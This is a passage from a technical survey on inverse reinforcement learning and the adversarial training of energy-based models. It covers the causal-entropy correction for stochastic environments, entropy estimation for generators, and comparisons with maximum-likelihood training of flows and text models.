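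Stronger guarantees exist for methods that follow the likelihood gradient without a discriminator. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) alternates one policy improvement with one stochastic gradient step on the reward. It proves that this method reaches a stationary solution at a known rate, and that if the reward is linear, this is the maximum-entropy IRL solution. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) explains that such proofs are difficult because the reward update can point far away from the direction that improves the likelihood when the policy is not yet optimal for the current reward.

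*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) gives guarantees for an algorithm that does not need a model of the environment. These guarantees hold only on average over runs, and the algorithm must re-estimate the value of every action in every state at each step, which may be infeasible in large problems.

These theorems do not cover a discriminator, but Gleave and Toyer examine one that classifies single actions, as AIRL does. They show that its gradient follows the likelihood if the learned function already equals the log-probability of each action under the best policy for some reward. Nothing guarantees that this condition ever holds during training, so they present the result as an intuition for why the method works, not a proof of convergence.

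### What goes wrong when the environment involves chance

Finn and colleagues' formula for p_θ assumes that each state is fully determined by the states and actions before it. In a footnote, they argue that the analysis is largely the same for stochastic environments, because the transition probabilities do not depend on θ and cancel from every likelihood ratio. They do cancel, but multiplying them into p_θ may give a distribution that no agent could produce.

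Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble that pays +3 or −3 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so the safe action is better. The trajectory model multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the environment's response:

- safe: exp(1) = 2.72
- gamble and win: 0.5 × exp(3) = 10.04
- gamble and lose: 0.5 × exp(−3) = 0.02

The total is 12.79, so the model gives the gamble a probability of (10.04 + 0.02)/12.79 = 0.787. The maximum causal entropy policy instead compares average rewards, and gives the gamble a probability of exp(0)/(exp(0) + exp(1)) = 0.269.

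| Outcome | Reward | Trajectory model | Maximum causal entropy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.213 | 0.731 |
| Gamble and win | 3 | 0.785 | 0.134 |
| Gamble and lose | −3 | 0.002 | 0.134 |

No policy can match the trajectory model, because an agent chooses only how often to gamble. It wins half of its gambles, so the probability of a win can't exceed 0.5. The trajectory model gives wins a probability of 0.785 and makes them 403 times as likely as losses. If the losing payoff were −100 instead of −3, the trajectory model would still give the gamble a probability of 0.787, while the causal policy would almost never take it.

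Gleave and Toyer describe the error as treating luck as something the agent can buy. In their example, a shortcut leads to the goal or to a penalty of 100 with equal chance, and the model acts as if a fixed cost of log 2 would secure the good outcome. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the error to how the model values an action. Writing V(s′) for the value of the next state, the trajectory model uses

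Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log 𝔼[exp(V(s′))]

and a single excellent outcome can dominate this average even if the others are terrible. For the gamble, Q is 2.31, compared with 1 for the safe action.

### How chance distorts the learned cost

Randomness in the environment disrupts the policy update less than the cost update. Any policy's trajectories follow the true transition probabilities, so these cancel from the reverse KL divergence and leave the expected reward plus the entropy of the actions. In the gamble example, the policy closest to the trajectory model therefore gambles with probability 0.269, although its divergence from the model is still 1.24. A program has to use the entropy of the actions alone. If it used the entropy of whole trajectories, the coin toss would add a bonus of log 2 to gambling and raise its probability to 0.424.

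The cost update still assumes that the trajectory model describes the demonstrator. Suppose the reward is θ times the payoff, the true θ is 1, and the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy policy. Suppose also that training starts with θ = 1 and a policy identical to the demonstrator's. The two sets of trajectories then have the same distribution, so the discriminator should output 1/2 for every outcome. With the best Z, the structured discriminator instead outputs 0.95 for a win and 0.05 for a loss. Its gradient is 0.73 instead of zero, so the next update lowers θ.

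The cost and policy updates balance at a θ of only about 0.06, where the policy gambles 48% of the time. Exact maximum likelihood under the trajectory model gives about 0.05, so most of the error comes from the model rather than the adversarial training. An agent that cared about payoffs would almost never lose a gamble under that model. The demonstrator loses half of its gambles, so the best explanation under the model is that it hardly cares about payoffs.

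### The causal formulation

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the model by changing which entropy it maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the uncertainty of the environment's responses, which the agent does not control. The policy with the greatest causal entropy that matches the demonstrator's average features has the form

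Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + 𝔼[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

A program computes these values backwards from the last step. The only difference from the trajectory model is that Q contains the plain average of V(s′). In deterministic environments, each action has just one possible next state, so the two formulas agree and the problem disappears.

In the gamble example, the causal policy takes the gamble with probability 1/(1 + exp(θ)), so a demonstrator who gambles 26.9% of the time implies θ = 1, which is correct. The likelihood gradient is still a difference between two averages, but the second average is over the trajectories of the best policy for the current reward. At θ = 1, the average payoff is 0.731 for both the demonstrator and that policy, so the gradient is zero. Guided cost learning would reweight the policy's trajectories to resemble the trajectory model,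 which raises their average payoff to 2.56. Its importance weights therefore cause the error, even when the estimate of Z is exact.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the causal policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among predictors that see the states one at a time. The earlier approach of multiplying in the transition probabilities lacks this guarantee. If the dynamics are known and the reward is linear in its features, the problem is convex and gradient methods find the maximum-likelihood solution.

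In a test of the causal method, Ziebart and colleagues generated five imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A controller optimised for the learned cost did at least as well on the true cost as the demonstrations did. A rival method, maximum margin planning, did poorly because no optimal controller behaves like an imperfect demonstrator. The experiment did not include the trajectory model, so it doesn't measure how much the causal correction contributes.

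The footnote in the 2016 paper cites Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, for the general case. In the causal form, the discriminator's term −c_θ(τ) − log Z would become the sum of Q − V over the steps, and computing Q and V requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for the current reward. Gleave and Toyer therefore regard guided cost learning as well-founded only for deterministic dynamics.

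Later work treats the correction as standard. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) make it by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal principle to large populations of interacting agents.

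The size of the error depends on how much chance affects the reward. When V varies only slightly, log 𝔼[exp(V)] exceeds 𝔼[V] by about half the variance of V. If the gamble paid +0.3 or −0.3, the trajectory model would give it a probability of 0.278, close to the causal policy's 0.269. The error may therefore be small for a robot arm with slight motor noise, but the learned cost could be seriously misleading for a task in which bad luck can ruin an otherwise good attempt.

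## Can energy-based models be trained this way?

Energy-based models can be trained this way if the generator has a computable density. Finn and colleagues proposed the method for energy-based models in general, as a replacement for slow Markov chains, but did not test it. *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (Gao, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2019) later applied a similar method to small images. Most other adversarial methods use generators without a computable density, so they omit the importance weights and approximate the generator's entropy. Both changes can distort the learned energy.

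### The recipe for a general energy

The 2016 proof never relies on τ being a trajectory. Replacing the cost c_θ(τ) with an energy E_θ(x) gives a training procedure for any kind of data:

1. Draw a batch of real items and a batch of generated ones, and compute log q(x) for all of them.
2. Update E_θ and log Z by training the classifier D_θ(x) = σ(−E_θ(x) − log Z − log q(x)) to tell the two batches apart.
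3. Update the generator to lower 𝔼_q[E_θ(x)] + 𝔼_q[log q(x)], which means producing items of low energy while keeping the entropy high.
4. Return to step 1.

Step 3 is easier for images than for robots. When a robot's dynamics are unknown, its policy has to learn by trial and error. An image generator and an energy network are both differentiable, so a program can calculate how each generator parameter affects the image's energy. Finn and colleagues suggested autoregressive models and normalising flows as generators.

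### Leaving out the importance weights

A few months before the equivalence paper, Kim and Bengio (2016), in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, had trained an energy with an ordinary generator. They took the exact likelihood gradient and put generated samples in the place of samples from the model:

∇L(θ) ≈ 𝔼_p[∇E_θ(x)] − 𝔼_q[∇E_θ(x)]

This gradient is correct if the generator matches the model exactly. Otherwise it is biased, and the bias can reverse the gradient's sign. Suppose again that items A, B and C have energies 0, 1 and 2 and data proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the generator produces them in proportions 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

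| Item | Exact gradient | Gradient without weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.165 | 0 |
| B | +0.055 | +0.050 |
| C | +0.110 | −0.050 |

The model gives C too low a probability, so training should lower C's energy. The unweighted gradient raises it instead, because the generator produces C more often than it appears in the data.

The bias remains even when the energy is correct. In the two-outcome example, suppose the energy difference has reached its true value, log 4, but the generator can only produce the two outcomes equally often. The unweighted gradient for the rare outcome's energy is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and it stays at −0.3 however high that energy rises. The structured discriminator's gradient is zero at log 4 for the same generator, which is the advantage Finn and colleagues claimed over the earlier method.

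Kim and Bengio trained the generator on the reverse KL divergence to the model, as in guided cost learning. Without a density they could not compute its entropy, so they used a substitute from batch normalisation, a layer that gives each unit's activations a standard spread and then multiplies them by a trainable scale s. Treating each activation as normally distributed, they added up the entropies:

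H(q) ≈ Σ ½ log(2πe s²)

Larger scales inside a network do not guarantee more varied output. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's scales and shifts by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the images unchanged, but raises the estimated entropy by 2.3 for every unit in the first of those layers. The entropy term is better understood as a regulariser that discourages the generator from collapsing. Kim and Bengio found it essential for plausible samples. Their evidence consists of pictures of two-dimensional patterns, handwritten digits, faces and bedrooms, and they give no scores for the samples or the energy.

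### When does the discriminator keep the density?

Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2016), in *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, dropped the probability model altogether. Their discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an item and then reconstructs it, and the energy is the reconstruction error. Training uses a margin m:

L_discriminator = 𝔼_p[E(x)] + 𝔼_q[max(0, m − E(x))]

L_generator = 𝔼_q[E(x)]

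The discriminator lowers the energy of real items and raises the energy of generated ones up to the margin m. The training objective includes neither a partition function nor the generator's entropy.

This energy does not estimate a density. If the data have proportions (0.8, 0.2) and the generator (0.5, 0.5), the best energies are 0 for the first outcome and the margin m for the second. They stay the same when the generator improves to (0.7, 0.3). The energy shows only which outcomes the generator produces too often. Zhao and colleagues proved that at equilibrium the generator matches the data and the energy is the same constant everywhere the data occur. When they used the discriminator to classify partly labelled digits, they had to shrink the margin gradually to zero to keep the energy from becoming flat.

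They also trained energy-based and ordinary GANs on handwritten digits with many combinations of layer counts, layer sizes and other settings. The energy-based version gave good samples more reliably, including in comparisons with 512 runs of each. This does not test Finn and colleagues' explanation for the stability they hoped for, because the energy-based GAN's discriminator never receives the generator's density.

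*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why the energy is flat. An ordinary generator's only training signal comes from the discriminator. If the discriminator still rated common items above rare ones after the generator had matched the data, the generator would shift towards the common items and stop matching. The two networks can therefore settle only if the discriminator rates everything equally.

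Dai and colleagues therefore gave the generator another signal, a convex function K of its distribution:

max over c, min over q: 𝔼_q[c(x)] − 𝔼_p[c(x)] + K(q)

At the optimum, q equals p and the cost c equals −∂K/∂q(x) plus a constant, so the choice of K determines what information the discriminator retains. The last column shows the result of this formula for data with proportions (0.8, 0.2).

| K(q) | Cost at the optimum, up to a constant | Rare outcome's cost minus common outcome's |
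|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | −log p(x) | 1.39 |
| Half the sum of q(x)² | −p(x) | 0.60 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 |

Using negative entropy recovers the energy of the data exactly. The rare outcome's energy is 1.39 higher than the common one's, but its log q is 1.39 lower. These differences cancel, so the generator stays where it is, because moving probability in either direction wouldn't improve its objective. The theory only partly determines the energy of items that never occur in the data.

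Adding an entropy term to an ordinary GAN does not have the same effect, because the optimal discriminator is constant once the generator matches the data, whatever the generator's loss. The structured discriminator still contains the energy function then, and the generator's loss already includes 𝔼_q[log q], the entropy term that Dai and colleagues recommend.

The paper's own generators had no computable density, so it tried two approximations of the entropy. One finds each sample's nearest neighbours in the batch and pushes the sample away from their average. The other trains an extra network to recover the noise z from the image G(z). If the network can do this reliably, different noise must be giving distinguishable images, so its success gives a lower bound on the entropy.

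To test the energies, they converted each discriminator's cost into a probability distribution on a two-dimensional grid and measured the KL divergence from the true distribution, where lower is better.

| Method | Four equal peaks | Two peaks, 90% and 10% | Two spirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 2.06 | 2.50 | 1.09 |
| Cost without an entropy term | 2.11 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| Entropy from the extra network | 0.64 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
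| Entropy from nearest neighbours | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

An entropy term improves the energy in every case, as the theory predicts, but the quality of the approximation also matters. On the uneven peaks, the extra network led to a lower energy for the rare peak than for the common one, when it should have been higher. Nearest neighbours did better there, but the method relies on straight-line distances, which mean little for images with thousands of pixel values, so Dai and colleagues had to use the extra network for colour photographs. Their samples of small photographs had an Inception score (a measure of how recognisable and varied generated images are) of 7.07, against 6.74 without the entropy term. This score does not show whether the image energies were accurate, because it only assesses the generator.

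### Flow contrastive estimation

Gao and colleagues avoided the entropy problem by using Glow, a normalising flow for images, as the generator. Their method comes from noise-contrastive estimation, with the flow as noise that adapts during training. The energy network and the flow share one objective:

V = 𝔼_p[log(p_θ/(p_θ + q))] + 𝔼_q[log(q/(p_θ + q))]

The energy network maximises V and the flow minimises it. V is the negative of the structured discriminator's loss, with log Z as a trainable parameter, so the energy network is updated as in the 2016 paper.

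The flow's update is different. Finn and colleagues train the generator on KL(q‖p_θ), whereas minimising V approximately minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data. The flow also learns directly from real images, because its density q(x) appears in the average over the data. Differentiating V with respect to q(x) at a single point gives

∂V/∂q(x) = log(1 − D_θ(x)) + (p_θ(x) − p(x)) / (p_θ(x) + q(x))

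The logarithm is the usual minimax signal. The fraction is zero when the energy is correct, and otherwise pushes the flow towards outcomes to which the model gives too little probability. Suppose the model and the flow both give two outcomes probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), while their proportions in the data are (0.8, 0.2). The generator loss from 2016 is already at its minimum, so that generator would not change until the energy improved. In flow contrastive estimation, the fraction is −0.3 for the first outcome and +0.3 for the second, so the flow immediately starts to produce the first outcome more often.

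Training alternates between the energy network and the flow. The energy network trains until it classifies more than half of the items correctly, and then the flow trains until that accuracy falls below half.

In the two-dimensional tests, the energy network had only four layers and the flow had the equivalent of 30, but the energy fitted the data better than flows trained by either this method or maximum likelihood. On a mixture of eight normal distributions, whose true density is known, the learned log-density had a lower mean squared error than the one from noise-contrastive estimation with fixed normal noise. The energy also fitted well when the flow matched the data imperfectly, which agrees with the theory that a structured discriminator can find the right energy without a perfect generator.

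The image tests used house numbers (SVHN), photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA), all at 32 by 32 pixels. To save time, Gao and colleagues began with a flow they had already trained by maximum likelihood. The next table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is better when lower. DCGAN is a standard convolutional GAN.

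| Generator | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, maximum likelihood | 41.70 | 45.99 | 23.32 |
| Glow, flow contrastive estimation | 20.19 | 37.30 | 12.21 |
| DCGAN | 21.40 | 37.70 | 12.50 |

They also measured how well each model predicts unseen images, in bits per dimension. This is the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value, so lower is again better.

| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
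|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, maximum likelihood | 2.17 | 3.35 | 3.49 |
| Glow, flow contrastive estimation | 2.25 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| Energy-based model | 2.15 | 3.27 | 3.40 |

The energy-based model appears to predict best, but its scores depend on the trained value of log Z, and Gao and colleagues advise treating them with caution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the lead of 0.08 bits per dimension over Glow is about 246 bits per image. The lead would vanish if the trained log Z were too low by about 170 nats. An error that small relative to the size of the image is hard to rule out without an independent estimate of Z.

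Other evidence does not depend on Z. Gao and colleagues froze the energy network after training it on SVHN and used its internal features to classify digits with 1,000 labelled examples. The error rate was 27.1%, compared with 45.0% for features from Kim and Bengio's method and 30.2% for the best Markov chain method, all with the same network structure. This result favours the classifier with a known density over the unweighted gradient, although good features do not prove that the density is accurate.

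Letting the noise adapt may also improve classification. With some labels available during training, an energy network trained only against noise from a fixed Glow model misclassified 8.5% of SVHN digits. Training both networks jointly then reduced the error to 6.35%, though part of the gain may come from the additional training.

### Estimating the generator's entropy

Many later methods return to ordinary generators and share one objective:

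min over θ, max over q: 𝔼_p[E_θ(x)] − 𝔼_q[E_θ(x)] + H(q)

Here H(q) is the generator's entropy. The objective is a form of maximum likelihood, because H(q) − 𝔼_q[E_θ(x)] equals log Z minus the KL divergence from the generator to the model. When the generator is imperfect, the objective therefore overestimates the model's likelihood, and an update can raise this estimate while lowering the true likelihood.

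*Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (Kumar, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) measures the generator's entropy through the mutual information between the noise z and the image G(z), which is how much each reveals about the other. An extra network estimates this by learning to distinguish matching pairs of noise and image from shuffled pairs. If the generator is deterministic and its outputs are discrete, the mutual information equals the entropy. For continuous images, the mutual information is infinite for almost any generator whose output depends on its noise, so the estimate is useful only because the extra network has limited ability to tell the pairs apart.

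Their generators covered the data well. When trained on images of three stacked handwritten digits, the method produced all 1,000 possible combinations, while a strong GAN called WGAN-GP produced 959. With four digits, it produced all 10,000 and WGAN-GP produced 9,538. On CIFAR-10, the generator's FID was somewhat worse, at 35.0 against 31.0 for WGAN-GP. The energies grew without limit during training, so Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the energy's slope at real data points. They attribute the growth to the adversarial game, but an unweighted gradient that keeps pushing past the correct energy would have the same effect.

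Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, added a little normal noise to each generated image, which gives the generator a density, though not one that a program can easily compute. Their method, VERA, needs only the direction in which log q(x) increases most steeply:

∇ₓ log q(x) = 𝔼[∇ₓ log q(x|z)], averaged over the values of z that could have produced x

The program has just generated x, so it already has one such z. VERA draws 20 more values close to it and weights them by how well they explain x. An earlier method ran a Markov chain to find suitable values, which took 28 gradient computations in sequence for every training step. VERA's weights are so uneven that the 20 draws are worth only about 1.3 independent samples, but Grathwohl and colleagues still measured a lower bias than for the Markov chain version.

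Their main experiment tests the learned density directly. They used a normalising flow as the energy-based model but did not let the training methods use its exact likelihood. After training, they computed the model's exact log-likelihood on unseen handwritten digits. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Training method | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exact maximum likelihood | −791 |
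| VERA | −1,138 |
| VERA without the entropy term | −1,214 |
| Maximum entropy generators | −1,219 |
| Best of three score-matching methods | −1,517 |
| Persistent contrastive divergence (Markov chains) | −4,207 |

VERA did best among the methods that don't need a normalised model, but was still far from exact maximum likelihood. The mutual-information estimator did no better than using no entropy term. Grathwohl and colleagues suspect that the estimator is too inaccurate in high dimensions.

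They also repeated the stacked-digit test, and VERA produced 999 of the 1,000 combinations with its entropy term and 998 without it. The complete coverage that Kumar and colleagues reported may therefore have depended little on their entropy estimate.

### Diffusion models as generators

A diffusion model turns noise into an image through many small steps, each of which adds a correction and some fresh noise. The density of each step has a simple formula, but the density of the final image requires an integral over all the paths that could have led to it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) treats the path as a trajectory and each step as an action. The next state is the chosen action, so the environment adds none of the randomness that complicates inverse reinforcement learning.

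Their method, DxMI, replaces the entropy of the final image with the entropies of the separate steps. For a model with T steps, where π is the density of a single step, the generator minimises

𝔼[E_θ(x_T) + τ Σₜ log π(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) + τ Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖² / (2sₜ²)]

Here τ sets the weight of the entropy, and sₜ controls how strongly the loss discourages large jumps. Apart from constants, the loss is an upper bound on τ times the reverse KL divergence from the generator to the model. Every term is computable, but the generator's optimum may differ from p_θ because the bound is not exact. The energy update uses the unweighted gradient plus a penalty on the squared energies, so it is also biased. To avoid differentiating through the whole path, DxMI also trains a value function that predicts the remaining cost from each intermediate state.

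Yoon and colleagues tested the method on eight normal distributions in two dimensions. They measured the distance between generated samples and the data, and how well the energy separated data from uniform noise. A lower distance is better, and the best possible separation score is about 0.906.

| Generator | Steps | Entropy weight τ | Sample distance | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 5 | none | 0.967 | none |
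| Ordinary diffusion | 1,000 | none | 0.123 | none |
| DxMI | 5 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.707 |
| DxMI | 5 | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.898 |
| DxMI | 5 | 1 | 1.030 | 0.842 |

Five steps with DxMI gave better samples than 1,000 ordinary steps. Removing the entropy term barely affected the samples but made the energy much worse, as Dai and colleagues had predicted for a generator with only one training signal. Too much entropy spoiled the samples. Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned existing diffusion models for images and report high-quality results in 4 or 10 steps.

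### How common is adversarial training of energies?

Adversarial training has not replaced Markov chains for training energy-based models. In 2024, Yoon and colleagues still described maximum likelihood with Markov chain sampling as the standard method. They cite seven earlier papers with an objective equivalent to theirs, so researchers have rediscovered the adversarial approach several times.

Markov chains remain attractive partly because they can produce good images with little effort. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) generated realistic images from short Langevin runs started from noise, but the images stopped looking like the data when the chains ran for longer. Training had shaped the energy to guide short runs to realistic images, but its low-energy regions did not correspond to probable images.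 The score of −4,207 for persistent contrastive divergence reflects a similar failure, since the model's approximate samples in that experiment looked like digits but its exact samples did not.

Some methods combine a generator with a Markov chain. *Learning Energy-Based Model with Variational Auto-Encoder as Amortized Sampler* (Xie, Zheng and Li, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder (a generator trained together with a network that infers its noise) to supply the chain's starting points. A short Langevin run improves each sample, and the method uses the improved samples to train both the energy function and the autoencoder. With the generator supplying starting points, the chain doesn't have to move between distant peaks of the distribution, and it corrects some of the generator's errors.

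Score matching avoids both samplers by fitting the slope of the log-density, because that slope does not depend on Z. Grathwohl and colleagues list drawbacks for each method: Markov chains are slow and unstable, score matching restricts the choice of network and can also be unstable, noise-contrastive methods scale poorly to high dimensions, and adversarial methods require a second network.

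## Why train adversarially when the likelihood is known?

A generator with a computable density can be trained directly by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. The structured discriminator in the 2016 construction requires that same density, so adversarial training needs some other justification. Finn and colleagues argue that a generator too weak to match the data produces more realistic samples when trained adversarially. Experiments on images partly support this. On text, maximum likelihood has mostly done better, and recent gains from training large language models adversarially are modest.

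### The argument from limited capacity

Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence, so a generator that can't match the data distribution spreads out to cover all the data and also covers the gaps where data almost never occur. Finn and colleagues suggest that samples from these gaps could be unrealistic images, nonsensical sentences or poor robot behaviour.

The earlier example of a single normal distribution fitted to two peaks, at −3 and +3, shows how large the effect can be. Here, a sample is realistic if it lies within two standard deviations of a peak, and in the gap if it lies between −1 and +1.

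| Distribution | Realistic samples | Samples in the gap | Average log-likelihood of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data's own | 95% | 2% | −2.11 |
| Wide fit (forward KL) | 64% | 25% | −2.57 |
| Narrow fit (reverse KL) | 95% | 2% | −10.42 |

A quarter of the wide generator's samples fall in the gap. The narrow generator's samples are as realistic as the data but cover only half of it, and this generator assigns the data a far lower likelihood than the wide one does.

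Adversarial training can lead to the narrow fit because the energy function and the generator are trained with different objectives. A flexible energy function learns the whole data distribution, with low energy at both peaks and high energy between them. The generator minimises the reverse KL divergence to that distribution, so it fits one peak rather than spreading probability across the gap.

This works only if the energy function is more flexible than the generator, as Finn and colleagues acknowledge. The energy also trains by maximum likelihood, so if it is inflexible, the distribution it defines spreads out too. If the energy in the example had to be quadratic in x, it could describe only a single normal distribution. Its best fit would be the wide one, which the generator would then match exactly. Finn and colleagues expect the energy to be more flexible than the generator in practice,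 because a flexible energy function is much easier to design than an equally flexible generator that can produce samples quickly.

### The comparison with behavioural cloning

Finn and colleagues compare this effect with a known problem in imitation learning. Behavioural cloning uses maximum likelihood to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Its training data include only states that the demonstrator visited. When the policy runs, a small mistake leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where another mistake is more likely, so the errors compound.

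For example, suppose a cloned policy goes wrong on 1% of its steps in 100-step episodes. If it always recovered at once, it would spend about one step per episode off course. If it never recovered, 63% of episodes would go wrong, and it would spend an average of 37 steps per episode off course.

Inverse reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own trajectories, so the policy encounters the states that its mistakes lead to, and the learned cost can teach it to recover. Models that generate text one word at a time have the same problem as cloned policies. They learn to predict each word from real text, but when generating text they have to continue from their own earlier words, a mismatch known as exposure bias.

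But compounding errors and limited capacity are separate problems. The two-peak generator produces each sample in a single step, so it has no errors to compound. A policy with ample capacity can still compound its errors if it is trained on too few demonstrations. So if a method outperforms behavioural cloning, the direction of the KL divergence isn't necessarily the reason.

Finn and colleagues say they show that the effect "occurs and is practically important", but they ran no experiment. They rely on the equivalence proof and earlier results from robotics. The proof shows that two algorithms make the same updates, but not how well those updates would work on images or text. The guided cost learning experiments also mainly compared the method with other inverse reinforcement learning methods, not with behavioral cloning.

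### Training the same flow both ways

Normalising flows allow a direct test, because researchers can train a flow by either method and then compute its exact likelihood. *Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) compared maximum likelihood, adversarial training and a weighted sum of the two objectives, using flows trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Its adversarial training used a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), whose discriminator, called a critic, gives each image a score instead of a probability.

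The MODE score in the table is similar to the Inception score but also measures whether the generated digits occur in the right proportions. Higher is better for both scores and for the log-likelihood, while lower is better for bits per dimension.

| Training | MNIST: MODE score | MNIST: log-likelihood | CIFAR-10: Inception score | CIFAR-10: bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.42 | 3,335 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
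| Adversarial | 9.24 | 1,604 | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Both | 9.37 | 3,343 | 3.90 | 4.21 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the Inception score on CIFAR-10 but made the likelihood much worse. The adversarially trained flow needed more than 8 bits per dimension to encode unseen photographs, which is worse than treating every pixel value as equally likely. Its likelihood kept getting worse as training continued. The likelihood was about equally poor on the training images, so memorisation was not the cause. Combining the adversarial and likelihood objectives gave the best results on both measures for digits, but for photographs the results fell between those of the two objectives used alone.

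Grover and colleagues also built a simple baseline by placing a small normal distribution around every training image. With a suitable width, this baseline beat the WGAN on both sample quality and likelihood. It generates slightly noisy copies of the training data, so a high MODE or Inception score doesn't prove that a generator has learned much.

Danihelka et al. (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, varied the generator's capacity, which makes their experiment more relevant to the argument. They trained flows with 7, 13 and 19 transformations on 32-by-32-pixel photographs of faces. The WGAN versions seemed to produce more coherent faces, most clearly with the shallowest flow. That flow learned only locally realistic patches with maximum likelihood but produced recognisable faces with adversarial training.

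This is what the capacity argument predicts, because the weakest generator should benefit most. However, the evidence is Danihelka and colleagues' own judgement of pictures. They also trained an independent critic to estimate each generator's distance from unseen faces. The deepest flow was the closest of those trained by maximum likelihood, but the shallowest and deepest were about equally close when trained adversarially, which again suggests that capacity matters less in adversarial training.

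The likelihoods were again worse than those of a uniform distribution, and Danihelka and colleagues investigated why. All 19,867 validation images received low probabilities, so a few unusual faces couldn't explain the result. The adversarially trained flow had concentrated its output on a thin, almost flat surface within the space of possible images. Its own samples averaged −1.12 bits per dimension, compared with 4.35 for samples from the flow trained by maximum likelihood. (The number can be negative because a density can exceed one.) Real faces lie slightly off the surface, where the density is close to zero.

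Neither experiment tests the 2016 construction, because neither critic receives the generator's density. The WGAN generator's loss also has no entropy term, so it doesn't penalise the generator for collapsing onto a thin surface. The generator loss in the 2016 paper includes 𝔼_q[log q], which the collapse would have raised by about 11,600 nats for each image of 3,072 colour values. A generator trained with that loss should therefore lose much less likelihood. Flow contrastive estimation gives its discriminator the generator's density, and its results fit this expectation, since its samples improved while its likelihood fell only slightly.

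### Text and the temperature test

Finn and colleagues hoped their approach would apply more widely to discrete problems such as language. Most text generators are autoregressive, so their density is easy to compute. By 2018, researchers had published many GANs for text, often reporting better samples than maximum likelihood training produced.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) argued that these comparisons ignored diversity. A text generator trained by maximum likelihood has a simple control called temperature. At temperature α, the generator raises each next-word probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to add up to one. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. Lower temperatures make the text safer but less varied, as adversarial training also does.

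One experiment used artificial text from a fixed, randomly initialised network, so the true probability of every sentence is known and quality can be measured exactly. The table shows the average negative log-probability of generated sentences under that network, where lower is better.

| Method | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
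| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At the usual temperature of 1, maximum likelihood ranks last in quality, so each adversarial method looks like an improvement. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 puts it ahead of them all. But quality alone is a bad measure, because at the temperature in the last row the model writes the same sentence over and over.

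Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models on both quality and diversity across a range of temperatures. They built their own text GAN from the best features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations for each dataset, but only a sixth as many for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood still gave better quality at every level of diversity. One adversarial alternative, cooperative training, matched maximum likelihood on the artificial text but not on real text.

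For generated news articles, BLEU measures quality by how many short phrases a sentence shares with real articles, and Self-BLEU measures repetitiveness by how many it shares with other generated sentences. With phrases of up to five words, LeakGAN scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 for repetitiveness. A model trained by maximum likelihood and sampled at a temperature of 0.8 had higher quality, at 0.32, and was less repetitive, at 0.41.

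Caccia and colleagues also found that the generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GAN configurations used long maximum-likelihood pre-training and very small learning rates, so adversarial training barely changed the pre-trained models. They conclude that exposure bias does less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training on discrete text.

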